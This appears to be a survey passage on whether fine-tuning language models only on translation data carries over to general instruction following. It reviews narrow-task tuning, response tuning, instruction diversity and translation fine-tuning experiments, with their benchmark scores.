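# Whether fine-tuning on translation alone gives language models general instruction following and explanation

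## What translation-only fine-tuning is and what would count as transfer

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first pretrain the model, adjusting its parameters until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning is any further training on a smaller, more specific set of examples. Translation-only fine-tuning uses only parallel data, meaning sentences or documents paired with their translations.

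Translation-only fine-tuning is meant to improve translation, especially for language pairs with little pretraining data. Its side effects are less clear. Some base models start following many kinds of instructions after training on one narrow task, but some released translation models can do little except translate.

Much of what is called translation training also uses other data, so it isn't translation-only. In *A Paradigm Shift in Machine Translation*, Xu, Kim and colleagues (2023) built their ALMA models by training Llama-2 first on ordinary text in six languages and then on parallel data. In *Tower+*, Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) used translation tasks for only about 22% of the examples in their supervised stage. What such models can do outside translation is therefore weaker evidence about the effect of parallel data alone.

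### Base models, instruction tuning and the loss

A base model is a model that has only been pretrained, and it continues text. If asked for a tiramisu recipe, it may continue with a request for a cake recipe, because a list of similar requests is a plausible document. This example comes from *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024). *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem as a mismatch between predicting the next token and doing what a user wants. Instruction tuning addresses this mismatch by fine-tuning the model on many different requests with good responses, which produces an instruction-tuned model.

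The distinction between the two kinds of model has become less clear because some developers now include instruction data in pretraining. Hewitt and colleagues used two base models partly for this reason. They had no guarantee that Llama-2-7B's pretraining data was free of instruction data, but the developers of the weaker OLMo-7B-Feb2024 had not intentionally included any.

Instruction tuning and translation-only fine-tuning normally use the same technique, supervised fine-tuning. The trainer supplies k pairs of instruction and response, and the optimiser changes the parameters so as to lower this quantity:

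loss = (1/k) Σ −log p(response | instruction)

The sum runs over the k pairs, and p is the probability that the model gives to the whole response after reading the instruction. Since the model works token by token, −log p(response | instruction) is also a sum, with one term for each response token. Each term is the negative log of that token's probability given the instruction and the response tokens before it. If a response has three tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2, the terms in base-2 logarithms are 1, 2 and 1, so the response adds 4 bits to the sum. It would add 0 bits if the model gave each token a probability of 1.

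For translation, the instruction contains the source sentence and the response is its translation. The example below follows the prompt in *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation* (Scholz, Thulke and colleagues, 2026), with an invented sentence pair.

| Piece of the training text | Content | In the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instruction | Act as a translation assistant and reply with the Spanish translation alone | No |
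| Request | Translate the given sentence into Spanish. | No |
| Source sentence | The library opens at nine. | No |
| Translation | La biblioteca abre a las nueve. | Yes |
| End marker | A special token that closes the reply | Usually |

*How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), a study of instruction tuning on open data, expresses this rule by multiplying each token's loss term by one if the token belongs to the response and by zero otherwise. The English sentence and the request still shape the model's prediction of the Spanish, but the model isn't trained to produce them. Because the wording of the request hardly varies between examples, a model can reach a low loss while using little more than the source sentence and the name of the target language. The objective doesn't require general attention to instructions, so any gain in it would be a side effect.

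*Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) also includes the instruction tokens in the loss, leaving out only the fixed template markers. Chatterjee and colleagues give the prompt and the response adjustable weights. A prompt weight of 0 and a response weight of 1 give the usual loss, while setting both to 1 gives the pretraining objective. With parallel data, a positive prompt weight would also train the model on source-language text, so models trained on identical sentence pairs with different weights could learn rather different things.

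Translation-only fine-tuning runs can also differ in which parameters they change. Full fine-tuning updates all of them. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and learns a correction to selected weight matrices, where each correction is the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 correction has about 131,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. Xu and colleagues offer a LoRA version of ALMA whose parallel-data stage trains about 0.1% of the parameters. LoRA is a natural candidate for limiting damage because training so few parameters might keep a model closer to its starting point.

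### Gaining an ability and keeping one

Whether a base model gains general instruction following from translation data is a separate question from whether an instruction-tuned model keeps the instruction following it already had, though discussions of translation training often merge the two. The same parallel data could make a base model slightly more likely to answer requests and also make an instruction-tuned model worse at answering them.

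A score taken after training cannot show whether a model gained an ability from the translation data or kept it from earlier training. For example, a translation model might score 30 out of 100 on a test of instruction following. If it started as a base model that scored 5, the translation data raised its score by 25 points. If it started as an instruction-tuned model that scored 70, it lost more than half of its earlier performance. Retention is the share of earlier performance that remains, and catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities through training on new data.

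Retention and gain need different baselines. Measuring retention means comparing an instruction-tuned model's responses to the same requests before and after translation fine-tuning. Scholz and colleagues do this with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and a million sentence pairs. Measuring gain means starting from a base model instead. It also helps to compare the result with the same base model after ordinary instruction tuning, which shows how much there was to gain. Hewitt and colleagues make this second comparison when they train base models on narrow tasks such as writing poems from titles.

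Test results also depend on the form of the request. A few-shot prompt contains worked examples before the real request, and a zero-shot prompt has none. A base model can fail zero-shot and succeed few-shot with no change to its parameters. Scholz and colleagues point out that earlier work on parallel data used few-shot prompts to bring abilities out of base models, whereas they test zero-shot, which is how people use these translation controls.

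### Elicitation and how to recognise it

If a base model starts writing recipes after training on translations, its knowledge of cooking came from pretraining, unless the parallel data included cookbooks. Its ability to match a request with an answer may also have come from pretraining. Bringing out an ability the model already had is called elicitation, as opposed to teaching a new one. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) explains that ordinary scores make the two hard to tell apart because a latent ability and an absent one can look identical zero-shot, and more training data can raise the score in both cases.

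The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that most fine-tuning is elicitation, meaning that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining and later tuning mainly determines how it responds. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, group the arguments for it into three kinds, based on whether they appeal to training on few examples, changing few parameters, or only using a good prompt. They put all three on one scale, the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on a task with access to the model's weights. If the task needs a long program without the model and a short one with it, most of the required information was already in the weights.

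The easiest comparison for translation-only fine-tuning is to give the base model a few example requests and answers and then ask it for a recipe. If it writes one, it had the ability before it was trained on the parallel data. A failure is less informative, because the prompt may have been poor.

Hewitt and colleagues have a test that doesn't require the model to generate text. Given an instruction, they check whether the base model assigns a higher probability to the proper response than to a response that belongs to some other instruction. The model can pass even if both probabilities are tiny and it would actually output neither response. A model that passes already connects requests with answers to some degree, and tuning may need only to make answers in general more likely.

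A researcher can also vary the amount of translation data. If a hundred sentence pairs improve recipe writing as much as a million do, elicitation is the better explanation. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* applies the same reasoning to parameters, training small random subsets of them and measuring how much of the gap between the pretrained and the fully fine-tuned model each subset closes. Training a randomly initialised network on the same parallel data would be a useful extra control, because it would show what translations can teach without pretraining. Vergara-Browne and colleagues include randomly initialised checkpoints alongside pretrained and post-trained ones.

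Donoway and colleagues propose a measure in bits, excess description length. For each training example, record the loss just before the model learns from it, subtract the finished model's average loss on fresh examples of the same kind, and add up the differences:

EDL = Σ (loss on example i before learning from it − final test loss)

The total estimates how much generalisable information the training put into the parameters. *Bits That Count*, which applies the measure to several model families, reports that elicitation needs orders of magnitude less of this information than teaching to reach comparable performance. But the fresh examples come from the same distribution as the training examples, so a figure computed on translations describes how the model learned to translate and does not show where an ability to write recipes came from.

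A model may give a correct answer in a format that the scoring software rejects. If it then learns the expected format from a few examples, its score jumps, which looks like a new ability. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the tokens that carry the answer, or normalising the outputs before scoring.

The same applies to losses. When a translation-tuned model stops answering questions, it may have lost the ability, or it may still have the ability but tend strongly to translate instead. If a few-shot prompt or a very short round of instruction tuning gets it answering again, the loss should not be called forgetting.

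### Near and far transfer

Psychologists who study whether practicing one skill improves another distinguish near transfer from far transfer, though the difference is one of degree. In an example from *Cognitive Training*, an article on that research, algebra practice that helps with geometry is near transfer, and algebra practice that helps with Chinese is far transfer.

Research on instruction tuning often uses a sharper rule. *Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) counts a task as unseen if training included none of its examples. It holds out 12 whole task categories for testing and drops any training task that shares a source dataset with a test task. This rule is too coarse for a model fine-tuned only on translations, because it counts nearly everything as unseen, even though some unseen requests resemble the training data far more than others.

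A model fine-tuned only on English–Spanish pairs, in both directions, might be given the sentence "I am with you there, what is your favorite movie?", which Scholz and colleagues use as an illustration.

The new request closest to the training task is to translate the text into German, which is the same operation with one word of the prompt changed. The model needs some German from pretraining, so success shows that training on one language pair carries over to another, but it isn't evidence that the model will follow other kinds of instructions.

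The next example is a request for a Spanish translation in a formal tone. The output is still Spanish, but the model now has to use formal words such as "con usted" and "su" instead of the informal "contigo" and "tu". Instructions that modify a translation, such as those about formality, grammatical gender or length, are called translation controls. A model that has learned to use only the source sentence will translate it fluently and accurately but ignore the request for formality.

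If the model is instead asked what "I am with you there" means in the same sentence, the right answer is an explanation (the speaker agrees), and a translation would be wrong. Correctly translating the idiom as "Estoy de acuerdo" doesn't show that the model can explain it.

The last request is for a tiramisu recipe, which shares only the layout of request and reply with the training data. If the model fails by continuing with more requests, it is behaving like a base model. If it answers "Dame una receta de tiramisú", it has translated the request instead of carrying it out. This is an example of format specialization, which means overfitting to the output format of the fine-tuning task.

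Near transfer is a change in behaviour on requests close to the training task, such as the German translation and the formal one. Far transfer is a change on requests unlike the training task, and the recipe is a clear example. The idiom is a borderline case. It counts as far transfer here because the answer has to be a different kind of text from a translation, but a model could well handle the idiom and still fail at recipes.

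"Change" includes losses as well as gains. Translation fine-tuning has affected a task other than translation if it leads a base model to start writing recipes or an instruction-tuned model to stop writing them.

### What the usual scores measure

Four measures recur in this research, and none of them covers all four requests.

COMET is a neural metric that scores a translation against a human reference. Xu and colleagues prefer it to the word-overlap score BLEU because it agrees better with human ratings. But COMET may give a high score to a translation that ignores an instruction, such as an informal translation when the user asked for a formal one. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) also warns that such summary metrics hide part of what fine-tuning does.

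The AlpacaEval win rate is the share of 805 prompts on which a language model judge prefers one model's answer to another's. A rate of 50% means the judge finds the two models equally good, and a length-controlled version corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. The win rate depends on the opponent and the judge, and it measures preference more directly than correctness.

IFEval gives a model 541 instructions, such as formatting requirements, and uses simple code to check whether the model followed each one. The score is the percentage it followed. IFEval doesn't measure the quality of the content, and Rei and colleagues suspect that training on similar checkable instructions can raise the score without a broader improvement.

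M-ArenaHard is a multilingual set of difficult, open-ended user prompts. A judge model compares each answer with a fixed baseline model's answer. A model that follows simple requests adequately can still lose almost every comparison with a strong baseline, so a score near zero does not prove that it follows no instructions.

COMET can score the response to the German request. The formal request needs a separate check for formal and informal wording, and AlpacaEval and M-ArenaHard can judge responses to requests like the recipe one. None of the four scores tests whether a model can explain an idiom in a source sentence, so that ability needs its own questions and grading.

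## Training base models on one narrow task other than translation

Much of the reason to expect general gains from translation data comes from experiments on other tasks. Hewitt and colleagues fine-tuned base models on a single narrow task, such as writing poems, then gave them everyday requests. For four of the five tasks they tried, the fine-tuned models answered these requests much better than the base models did. None of the five tasks was translation, so the experiments don't show whether parallel data has the same effect.

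### Five tasks and their win rates

Hewitt and colleagues used Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B-Feb2024 with five training sets, each of which paired short requests with a single kind of response. The coding set has 374 requests for small pieces of Python, with the matching code. The maths set has 1,000 school word problems, each with a derivation in English and arithmetic. The 1,000 recipe requests all read "Recipe for" followed by the name of a dish, and the 571 poem requests all read "Write a poem called" followed by a title. Each of the 1,000 chess requests gives the ratings of two players, and the response is the list of moves from a game between them.

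They updated all the parameters of each model. They also tuned the same base models on LIMA, a set of 1,030 varied requests with carefully chosen responses, and measured each narrow model's AlpacaEval win rate against the LIMA model. The win rates below are averages over five training runs.

| Fine-tuning data | Examples | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B-Feb2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0 | 2.4% | 4.7% |
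| Maths problems | 1,000 | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 571 | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Python snippets | 374 | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Recipes | 1,000 | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 1,000 | 2.1% | 6.3% |

All of these win rates are far below the 50% that would indicate parity. Even the maths-tuned Llama-2 loses about three comparisons in four, against a 7-billion-parameter model tuned on only a thousand examples. That is poor for an assistant, but much better than the untuned model, which wins only about one comparison in forty. Hewitt and colleagues found that output typical of a base model scores in the low single digits, while models that give reasonable responses score above about 10%. By that rough standard, every task except chess produced some instruction following, though the coding-tuned OLMo barely meets it. In a blog post about the work, Hewitt and colleagues concede that the answers "aren't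 amazing".

Maths came first and chess last with both base models, but recipes did better than Python with OLMo and slightly worse with Llama-2. The training sets differ in size, subject and style, so the table can't show which property of a task makes it useful.

How Hewitt and colleagues decided when to stop training also affects how far their results apply. They tried between 5 and 20 passes over the data and chose the number by testing each model on 56 general requests, written partly by hand and partly with GPT-4. (Some of these requests ask for translations, but they were used only for testing.) The win rates in the table therefore come from the stopping point that worked best for general requests. Someone who wanted a good poetry model would choose the stopping point by the quality of the poems, and might end up with a model that is worse at other tasks.

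The training runs were also short, at twenty passes over 1,000 examples, or 20,000 examples counting repeats. A single pass over a million sentence pairs contains 50 times as many, and during a run that long a model could start answering requests and later stop.

### Chess, and when the training style carries over

Fine-tuning on chess left Llama-2's win rate essentially unchanged and raised OLMo's by less than two points, with a standard deviation of about one point across runs. When Hewitt and colleagues asked the chess-tuned model how US states got their names, it replied with a chess game, as it did to nearly every other prompt. The recipe-tuned model began its answer with a hyphen, as every recipe in its training data does, but then gave a somewhat coherent answer.

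Hewitt and colleagues suspect that chess openings partly cause this failure. Most games start with one of a few moves, so the first few tokens of a chess response are predictable, and a model might learn to produce them whatever the request. Translations start in as many ways as their source sentences do, so if the researchers are right, training on parallel data should be less likely to cause the failure. They didn't test this explanation, for example by training on games with the opening moves removed.

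They did examine when the maths style carries over. For each request in LIMA, they measured how closely it resembled the maths problems, and whether the maths-tuned model's response was closer to the maths derivations or to ordinary LIMA responses. They compared the texts using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Requests that closely resembled maths problems got responses in the style of the training data, with its special notation for calculations. Most other responses looked normal except that they ended with a line of four hash signs and a number, which is how the maths dataset marks a final answer.

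This finding is hard to apply to translation. A request for a recipe looks nothing like a maths problem, but it may be much harder to distinguish from parallel data, which can contain sentences on any subject, including requests. A model that keeps its training style on inputs similar to its training examples could then translate requests instead of answering them.

From the tasks they tested, Hewitt and colleagues conclude that a model tuned for one task may still behave like a general chatbot when a user asks for something else. They advise developers who deploy such a model to test it as they would a general chatbot.

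### Training on responses without requests

Hewitt and colleagues also removed the requests. In this method, called response tuning, the model trains on the responses from an instruction dataset, with each request left blank. The researchers recall that John Hewitt expected this to produce a nonsense model and ran the experiment only to make sure that it didn't work.

Training on responses alone, without the requests, worked better than training on any of the narrow tasks. Using the LIMA responses, Hewitt and colleagues measured win rates of 43.3% for Llama-2 and 43.7% for OLMo against the same base models tuned on the full LIMA pairs. The models must have learned how responses relate to requests mostly in pretraining. This fits the paper's finding that base models already rank matching responses above mismatched ones.

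Information about requests might still have reached the model in two ways. First, the training text labeled the user and the assistant, which might suggest a conversation. Replacing these labels with the letters A and B lowered Llama-2's win rate only slightly, to 41.8%. Second, some responses begin by restating the request. GPT-4 identified 99 of these among the 1,030 and rewrote them without the restatement. OLMo still reached a 43.3% win rate after this change, although the results varied more from run to run.

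An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, tested the same idea on the newer models Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Gemma 2 (two sizes). They trained the models on only the responses from three instruction datasets of about 1,000, 15,000 and 52,000 examples. With GPT-4 as the judge, these models had win rates of 35–46% against models trained on the same data with the requests included.

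They also had three students rate answers to 805 test requests. The students rated 73–94% of the response-tuned models' answers as excellent, compared with 84–97% for the instruction-tuned models and 1–6% for the untuned ones. When the students compared two answers directly, they judged them tied in 67–88% of cases. The automatic comparison has no ties, so a model could have a win rate of around 40% even if people usually found its answers as helpful as the other model's. Hewitt and colleagues didn't collect human ratings for their poem and maths models, so it is unclear how many of those models' answers people would accept.

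Models trained on responses without the requests did perform worse in some ways. When An and colleagues read cases where these response-tuned models had lost to instruction-tuned ones, they found that the instruction-tuned models had often chosen a format better suited to the request. The gap was larger when the model had to reserve one kind of response for one kind of request. An and colleagues added refusals to the training responses, without the matching unsafe requests, and then tested the models on new unsafe requests. Gemma-2-9B refused nearly as often as a model trained on request-response pairs. Mistral did much worse. With 500 refusals added to responses from the Alpaca dataset, it refused 49% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 89% after training on pairs.

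### Training on ordinary text

The responses in these datasets were written as answers to something, but An and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 passages from news articles. GPT-4o had first rewritten the passages in the tone of a friendly assistant, so they were no longer ordinary news. On a scale from 1 to 5, GPT-4's average rating of the model's answers rose from 2.12 to 3.24 after this training, compared with 3.70 after training on LIMA responses. The model could explain how bees make honey and how to cook a French omelette.

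Xie, Syu and Lee (2024), in *Non-instructional Fine-tuning*, examined how much the effect of fine-tuning depends on who wrote the training text. They cut 80,000 web texts in two at a random point and had a chat model write a new second part for each. They then trained base models to continue each first part with the new second part, and tested the models on MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 rates answers to 80 multi-turn questions on a 10-point scale.

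| Second part of each text | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B-v0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 3.88 | 3.73 |
| Original web text | 3.82 | 3.57 |
| Written by GPT-4-turbo | 5.12 | 7.29 |

Training on the original texts didn't help, but training on GPT-4-turbo's continuations raised Mistral's score above the 6.84 of its developer's first instruction-tuned version. Hidden instructions in the continuations don't seem to explain the improvement. GPT-4o classified only 0.7% of a sample as instruction data, and filtering out instructions and conversations before training on 1,000 examples changed Mistral's score from 6.28 to 6.26.

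Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the models may partly be imitating GPT-4's style, which GPT-4 might reward as the judge. Continuations written by Anthropic's Claude 3 models also raised the scores, so a preference for GPT-4's own style can't be the only cause, but the judge may still favor the way assistants write in general.

Xie and colleagues also trained Llama-3-8B on a larger set of 300,000 continuations, and how it compared with the official instruction-tuned version depended on the test. The continuation-trained model won 33.3% of comparisons on Arena Hard, a set of difficult user questions, while the official version won 20.6%. On IFEval, the continuation-trained model scored 36.0% and the official version scored 76.1%. Much of the official version's advantage on IFEval must come from something other than having instructions in its training data, because the same base model scored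 only 38.6% after tuning on 300,000 instruction conversations generated by Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

The failure of the original web text seems to conflict with Hewitt and colleagues' results, since their poetry set includes Shakespeare and still produced a win rate of 22.9%. The reason may be that each poem in that set is a complete reply to a request, laid out as a conversation, while the second part of a web article just continues the article. Neither group tested this explanation. If it is right, parallel data is closer to the poems than to the web articles, because each translation is a complete reply to a short request.

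Neither An and colleagues nor Xie and colleagues trained models on a single narrow task, and all their base models date from 2024 or earlier. Hewitt and colleagues tested narrow-task training on two 7-billion-parameter models. Base models from 2025 and 2026 could respond differently, partly because instruction data has become more common in pretraining.

### The variety of instructions

Research on the variety of training instructions seems to suggest the opposite, because it finds that narrow training doesn't generalise. In *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024) used a toy version of instruction following in which each instruction is a rule for replacing one string of letters with another. For example, replacing "an" with "or" turns "banana" into "borana", since the rule applies only to the first match. They trained small models from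 scratch on a million examples, varied the number of rules those examples covered, and tested the models on rules that weren't in the training data.

The models' ability to generalise rose sharply at around 400 training rules. Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never generalised, even though they saw each rule thousands of times. They always generalised when trained on 1,000 or more, even if that meant seeing each rule only a handful of times.

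In another version of the task, some rules didn't apply to their input, and the model was supposed to return the input unchanged. Models trained on only a few rules copied every input, including the ones they should have changed. This resembles, on a smaller scale, the chess model's habit of answering everything with a game.

Models trained on a large number of rules didn't generalise to less restricted rules if the training rules were all of one kind. When every training rule involved strings with repeated letters, such as "aaabbbccc", accuracy on less restricted rules was zero. Models trained on a mix of three restricted families of rules generalised beyond all three, provided the total number of rules was large enough.

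Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in a pretrained model. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 40,000 examples in which it had to replace a word in a sentence and encrypt the new word by shifting its letters along the alphabet. When the training examples contained few distinct instructions, the model succeeded only on cases where it had to leave the sentence unchanged.

Pretraining could contribute less in these experiments than in Hewitt and colleagues'. The small models had no pretraining, so they had no existing abilities to elicit. For Llama-2, Zhang and colleagues chose a harder task because language models already learn simple replacement in pretraining. Their results are about teaching a model to carry out new instructions. A model can need hundreds of different instructions for that but very few to start using what it already knows. Zhang and colleagues list the artificial tasks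 as a limitation because such tasks may leave out the role of knowledge from pretraining.

In *Only-IF*, Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024) moved to real instruction data, which allows a more direct comparison. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B-v0.3 either on maths, coding and logic problems alone or on a mixture of these and broader data, and measured instruction following with IFEval.

| Fine-tuning data | Total examples | IFEval score |
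|---|---|---|
| Maths, coding and logic only | 20,000 | 25.3 |
| Maths, coding and logic only | 80,000 | 24.7 |
| Half maths, coding and logic, half broad instructions from OpenOrca | 20,000 | 43.9 |

Quadrupling the narrow data did not improve the score, but replacing half of the smaller set with varied requests raised it by almost 19 points. The table has no score for Mistral before any fine-tuning, so it doesn't show whether the narrow data raised the score, lowered it or left it unchanged. The result therefore doesn't contradict Hewitt and colleagues.

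Hewitt and colleagues' comparison can be read as a test of variety, because their maths set and LIMA have nearly the same number of examples. The model tuned on LIMA beats the one tuned on maths about three times in four. Variety may not explain the whole difference, since LIMA's responses are also better suited to general requests. Still, both groups' results are consistent with the idea that narrow data gets a base model to answer requests at all and varied data makes it answer them much better.

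Some variety in the training data can help with the narrow task itself. When Zhang and colleagues tuned a coding model on 20,000 examples, replacing 2,000 coding examples with general requests raised its average score on coding tests from 64.2 to 67.1. Replacing 5,000 raised it only to 64.5.

By these standards, parallel data has hardly any variety. Ten language pairs, used in both directions with one fixed wording, make twenty instructions, all for the same operation. The thresholds of 300 and 1,000 apply to the string task and are not requirements for language models in general, but they suggest that adding millions of sentence pairs would be a poor substitute for adding other kinds of request.

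### Learning instructions or output formats

Even models trained on hundreds of tasks may not learn to use their instructions in the way their scores suggest. Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, trained a 770-million-parameter T5 model on *Super-NaturalInstructions*, where each prompt normally contains a task definition and worked examples. In an altered version, they reduced the definition of each classification task to a list of the possible labels and deleted the definitions of the other tasks, most of which required writing text.

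Models trained and tested on these stripped prompts did almost as well on unseen tasks as models given full definitions. The stripped prompts still contained two worked examples, so a model could often infer the task. In a separate experiment, Kung and Peng kept the definitions but trained with a worked example whose answer was wrong. This also made almost no difference with up to 50 training examples per task.

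To find out where the gains came from, Kung and Peng introduced a baseline that picks at random from the allowed labels of a classification task, which was right 42.6% of the time. The untuned model was right 12.8% of the time. Training on a single example per task raised its accuracy to 43% and the share of its answers that were valid labels from 27% to 97%, so it had apparently learned which answers were allowed but little about which of them was correct. With 200 examples per task, its accuracy reached 52%, so it eventually learned more than the format.

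Results were similar for a larger model, LLaMA-7B. After it was tuned on the same tasks, stripping the definitions lowered its scores by only about 3 points on both classification and writing tasks. Alpaca, a LLaMA model already tuned on 52,000 varied requests, depended more on the definitions. When Kung and Peng stripped them without training Alpaca further, its scores fell by 3.4 points on classification and 9.6 points on writing tasks.

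Random guessing can't explain Hewitt and colleagues' results, because a model can't write a recipe by picking from a list of labels. Learning the right output format doesn't explain them either, since training on poems teaches the wrong format for almost every AlpacaEval request. Kung and Peng also note that pretrained models may already understand instructions to some degree, a possibility they did not study. Their baseline still matters for multiple-choice benchmarks, where a base model's gain after translation-only fine-tuning could come from learning the answer format alone.

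## Training base models on translation

Researchers have trained base models on parallel data many times, nearly always to improve their translations. The best-known experiments date from 2022 to 2024 and use models that developers have since replaced. In some of these experiments, researchers also tested the models on requests outside the training data, such as other language pairs, formal or informal translations, and trivia questions. In none did they test the everyday requests that base models handled better after training on poems or maths problems.

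### A few dozen sentence pairs

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Translate*, asked how little parallel data a base model needs to translate well. They fine-tuned all the parameters of Llama-2-7B on sentence pairs matching English with Czech, German, Japanese, Russian or Chinese, in both directions. Each training example used one of 31 wordings of the request to translate. The training sets ranged from 16 pairs to the full 74,623. They tested the models in 11 translation directions and scored the output with COMET, on a scale from 0 to 100.

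Trained on only 32 pairs, or three to four per direction, the model matched or beat three 7-billion-parameter models with general instruction tuning, including Llama-2's chat version. Increasing the data from 32 to 1,024 pairs added about 2 COMET points, and the full set added only another half point. Since 32 sentence pairs can hardly teach a model Czech or Japanese, Zhu and colleagues conclude that the training mainly brings out an ability from pretraining. They saw a similar pattern with Mistral-7B and Llama-2-13B.

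Worked examples in the prompt were less effective than tuning. With one or three of them, the untuned Llama-2 translated worse on average than its chat version, although for Chinese and Japanese output one example sometimes beat tuning on 32 or 64 pairs. The researchers didn't score the untuned model without worked examples because it sometimes started with an acceptable translation and then kept writing. Tuning on the 32 pairs therefore probably helped partly by teaching the model to stop, which could help with other kinds of request too.

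Zhu and colleagues then trained models on 1,024 translation pairs in a single direction. Models trained only on German to English or only on Chinese to English could translate into English from all the test languages, with at least 98.6% of the COMET score of a model trained on all directions. Models trained on English to German, English to Chinese, or translation between French and German did only slightly worse than the all-direction model when translating from English into the other languages.

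This near transfer did not occur when the examples were in the prompt. The untuned model scored 75.0 on German-to-English translation with three German-to-English examples in its prompt, but 44.4 with three English-to-German examples.

### How training into English goes wrong

The models trained only to translate into English were much worse at translating out of it. Zhu and colleagues found that the outputs often just repeated the English source sentence. They suspect that the models wrongly treated the task as writing English.

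If all the training examples are translations from German into English, every request names English as the target language and every response is in English. The examples therefore fit both the rule "write this sentence in the language the request names" and the rule "write this sentence in English". The loss can't favour the first rule, because both rules give the same response to every training example.

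If a user asks for a German translation of "The library opens at nine," a model following the first rule writes German. Under the second rule, it has to write an English sentence with the same meaning, and the easiest one is the source itself, so the model copies it and seems to have ignored the request.

Training in both directions prevents this, because some responses are then not in English. With 1,024 pairs, models trained only to translate between English and German did as well on average as models trained on all ten directions.

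Models can also learn the style of the training translations. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the German side of English-to-German pairs with word-by-word translations, the model also translated word by word in other directions. It translated a German sentence meaning "I find that really annoying" as "The find I honestly said very annoying."

Training in only one translation direction did more damage in a later experiment. In *Just Go Parallel*, Qorib, Li and Ng (2025) trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on 162 billion tokens of mostly English text and then on about 2 billion tokens of parallel data. After training from English into Indonesian, the model scored 44.2 BLEU in that direction and 0.07 in the opposite one. A comparison model trained without parallel data scored 1.5 in the opposite direction. Including five worked examples in the prompt did not help.

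The two results are compatible. Zhu and colleagues used about a thousand translation pairs, while Qorib and colleagues used tens of millions. Only 0.19% of the smaller model's original training text was Indonesian, and the comparison model could barely translate from the language, so one-direction training had little existing ability to bring out.

### Language pairs outside the training data

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Eliciting the Translation Ability of Large Language Models via Multilingual Finetuning*, tested more systematically how far the ability to follow translation instructions generalizes. They fine-tuned XGLM-7.5B, a base model pretrained on 30 languages. Each training example consisted of the word "Translation", the name of the source language, the source sentence, the name of the target language and the translation. They computed the loss on all of this text, including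 the source sentences.

They trained one version on 16 translation directions among seven languages, leaving out six other languages, and another on all 156 directions among the 13 languages. The table gives average BLEU scores. The untuned model received eight worked examples in its prompt.

| How the test direction relates to the 16 training directions | Untuned, 8 examples | Tuned on 16 directions | Tuned on all 156 |
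|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction | 14.5 | 15.7 | 16.7 |
| Opposite direction only | 14.5 | 13.7 | 16.8 |
| Both languages present, but never paired | 11.2 | 12.6 | 14.6 |
| Source language absent | 13.5 | 14.9 | 17.6 |
| Target language absent | 13.6 | 14.5 | 17.0 |
| Both languages absent | 14.6 | 15.3 | 18.4 |

Training on 16 directions helped even when neither language of the test pair was in the fine-tuning data. The gain was only 0.7 BLEU, but it was measured against a model that had been given eight worked examples. Scores fell only for directions whose opposite was in the training data, where the model often wrote in the wrong language. This drop disappeared when the researchers increased the number of language pairs from 16 to 30, although none of the added pairs included any of the 13 test languages.

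Li and colleagues also counted how often the model failed to follow the request. Adding unrelated language pairs soon stopped it from copying the source sentence and reduced the number of translations that were far too long or too short. Output in the wrong language became rarer but remained a problem, and repeated phrases did not clearly decrease. Adding single sentences labelled with the name of their language reduced both problems. For Bulgarian-to-Arabic translation, it cut wrong-language output from 10.4% to 2.6% in the version tuned on 16 directions.

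The researchers then compared translations using only test sentences without any of these failures. A model tuned on 150 other language pairs translated these about as well as the untuned model with eight worked examples. The scores were 27.5 and 27.0 BLEU for Russian to French, 11.6 for both models on Bulgarian to Arabic, and 9.2 and 9.7 for Catalan to Tamil. Training on unrelated pairs had made the model more reliable at carrying out the request without making its successful translations much better, as would be expected if the training elicited an ability the model already had.

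Later work found more benefit from training on many languages than Zhu and colleagues did. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* reports that, in experiments with 132 translation directions, the models fine-tuned on the most languages did best. They beat models trained on fewer languages even on the language pairs those models had trained on, though the benefit may level off beyond a certain number of languages.

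All of this is still near transfer, since only the two language names change between instructions in Li and colleagues' experiments.

### Formality, technical terms and context

A model can translate better on average while becoming worse at adjusting its translations. In *The Fine-Tuning Paradox*, Stap, Hasler and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters and Falcon models with 7 and 40 billion. They used up to 89,000 human translations between English and German, Russian or Chinese, and for some models up to 1.4 million pairs from the web.

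COMET scores on a general test set mostly rose, but three other abilities got worse after as few as 18,000 pairs.

In the formality test, the models received five examples of formal or informal German translations and then had to translate with the same level of formality. LLaMA-7B used the right form in 98.2% of informal cases before fine-tuning and in 86.2% afterwards. Accuracy fell more for informal translation than for formal, probably because the training translations were mostly formal.

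For technical text, the prompt contained five example translations from the same field. LLaMA-7B's COMET score for translating COVID-19 material from English into Russian fell from 83.1 to 82.3. The drop was small, but it happened at a stage when general translation was improving.

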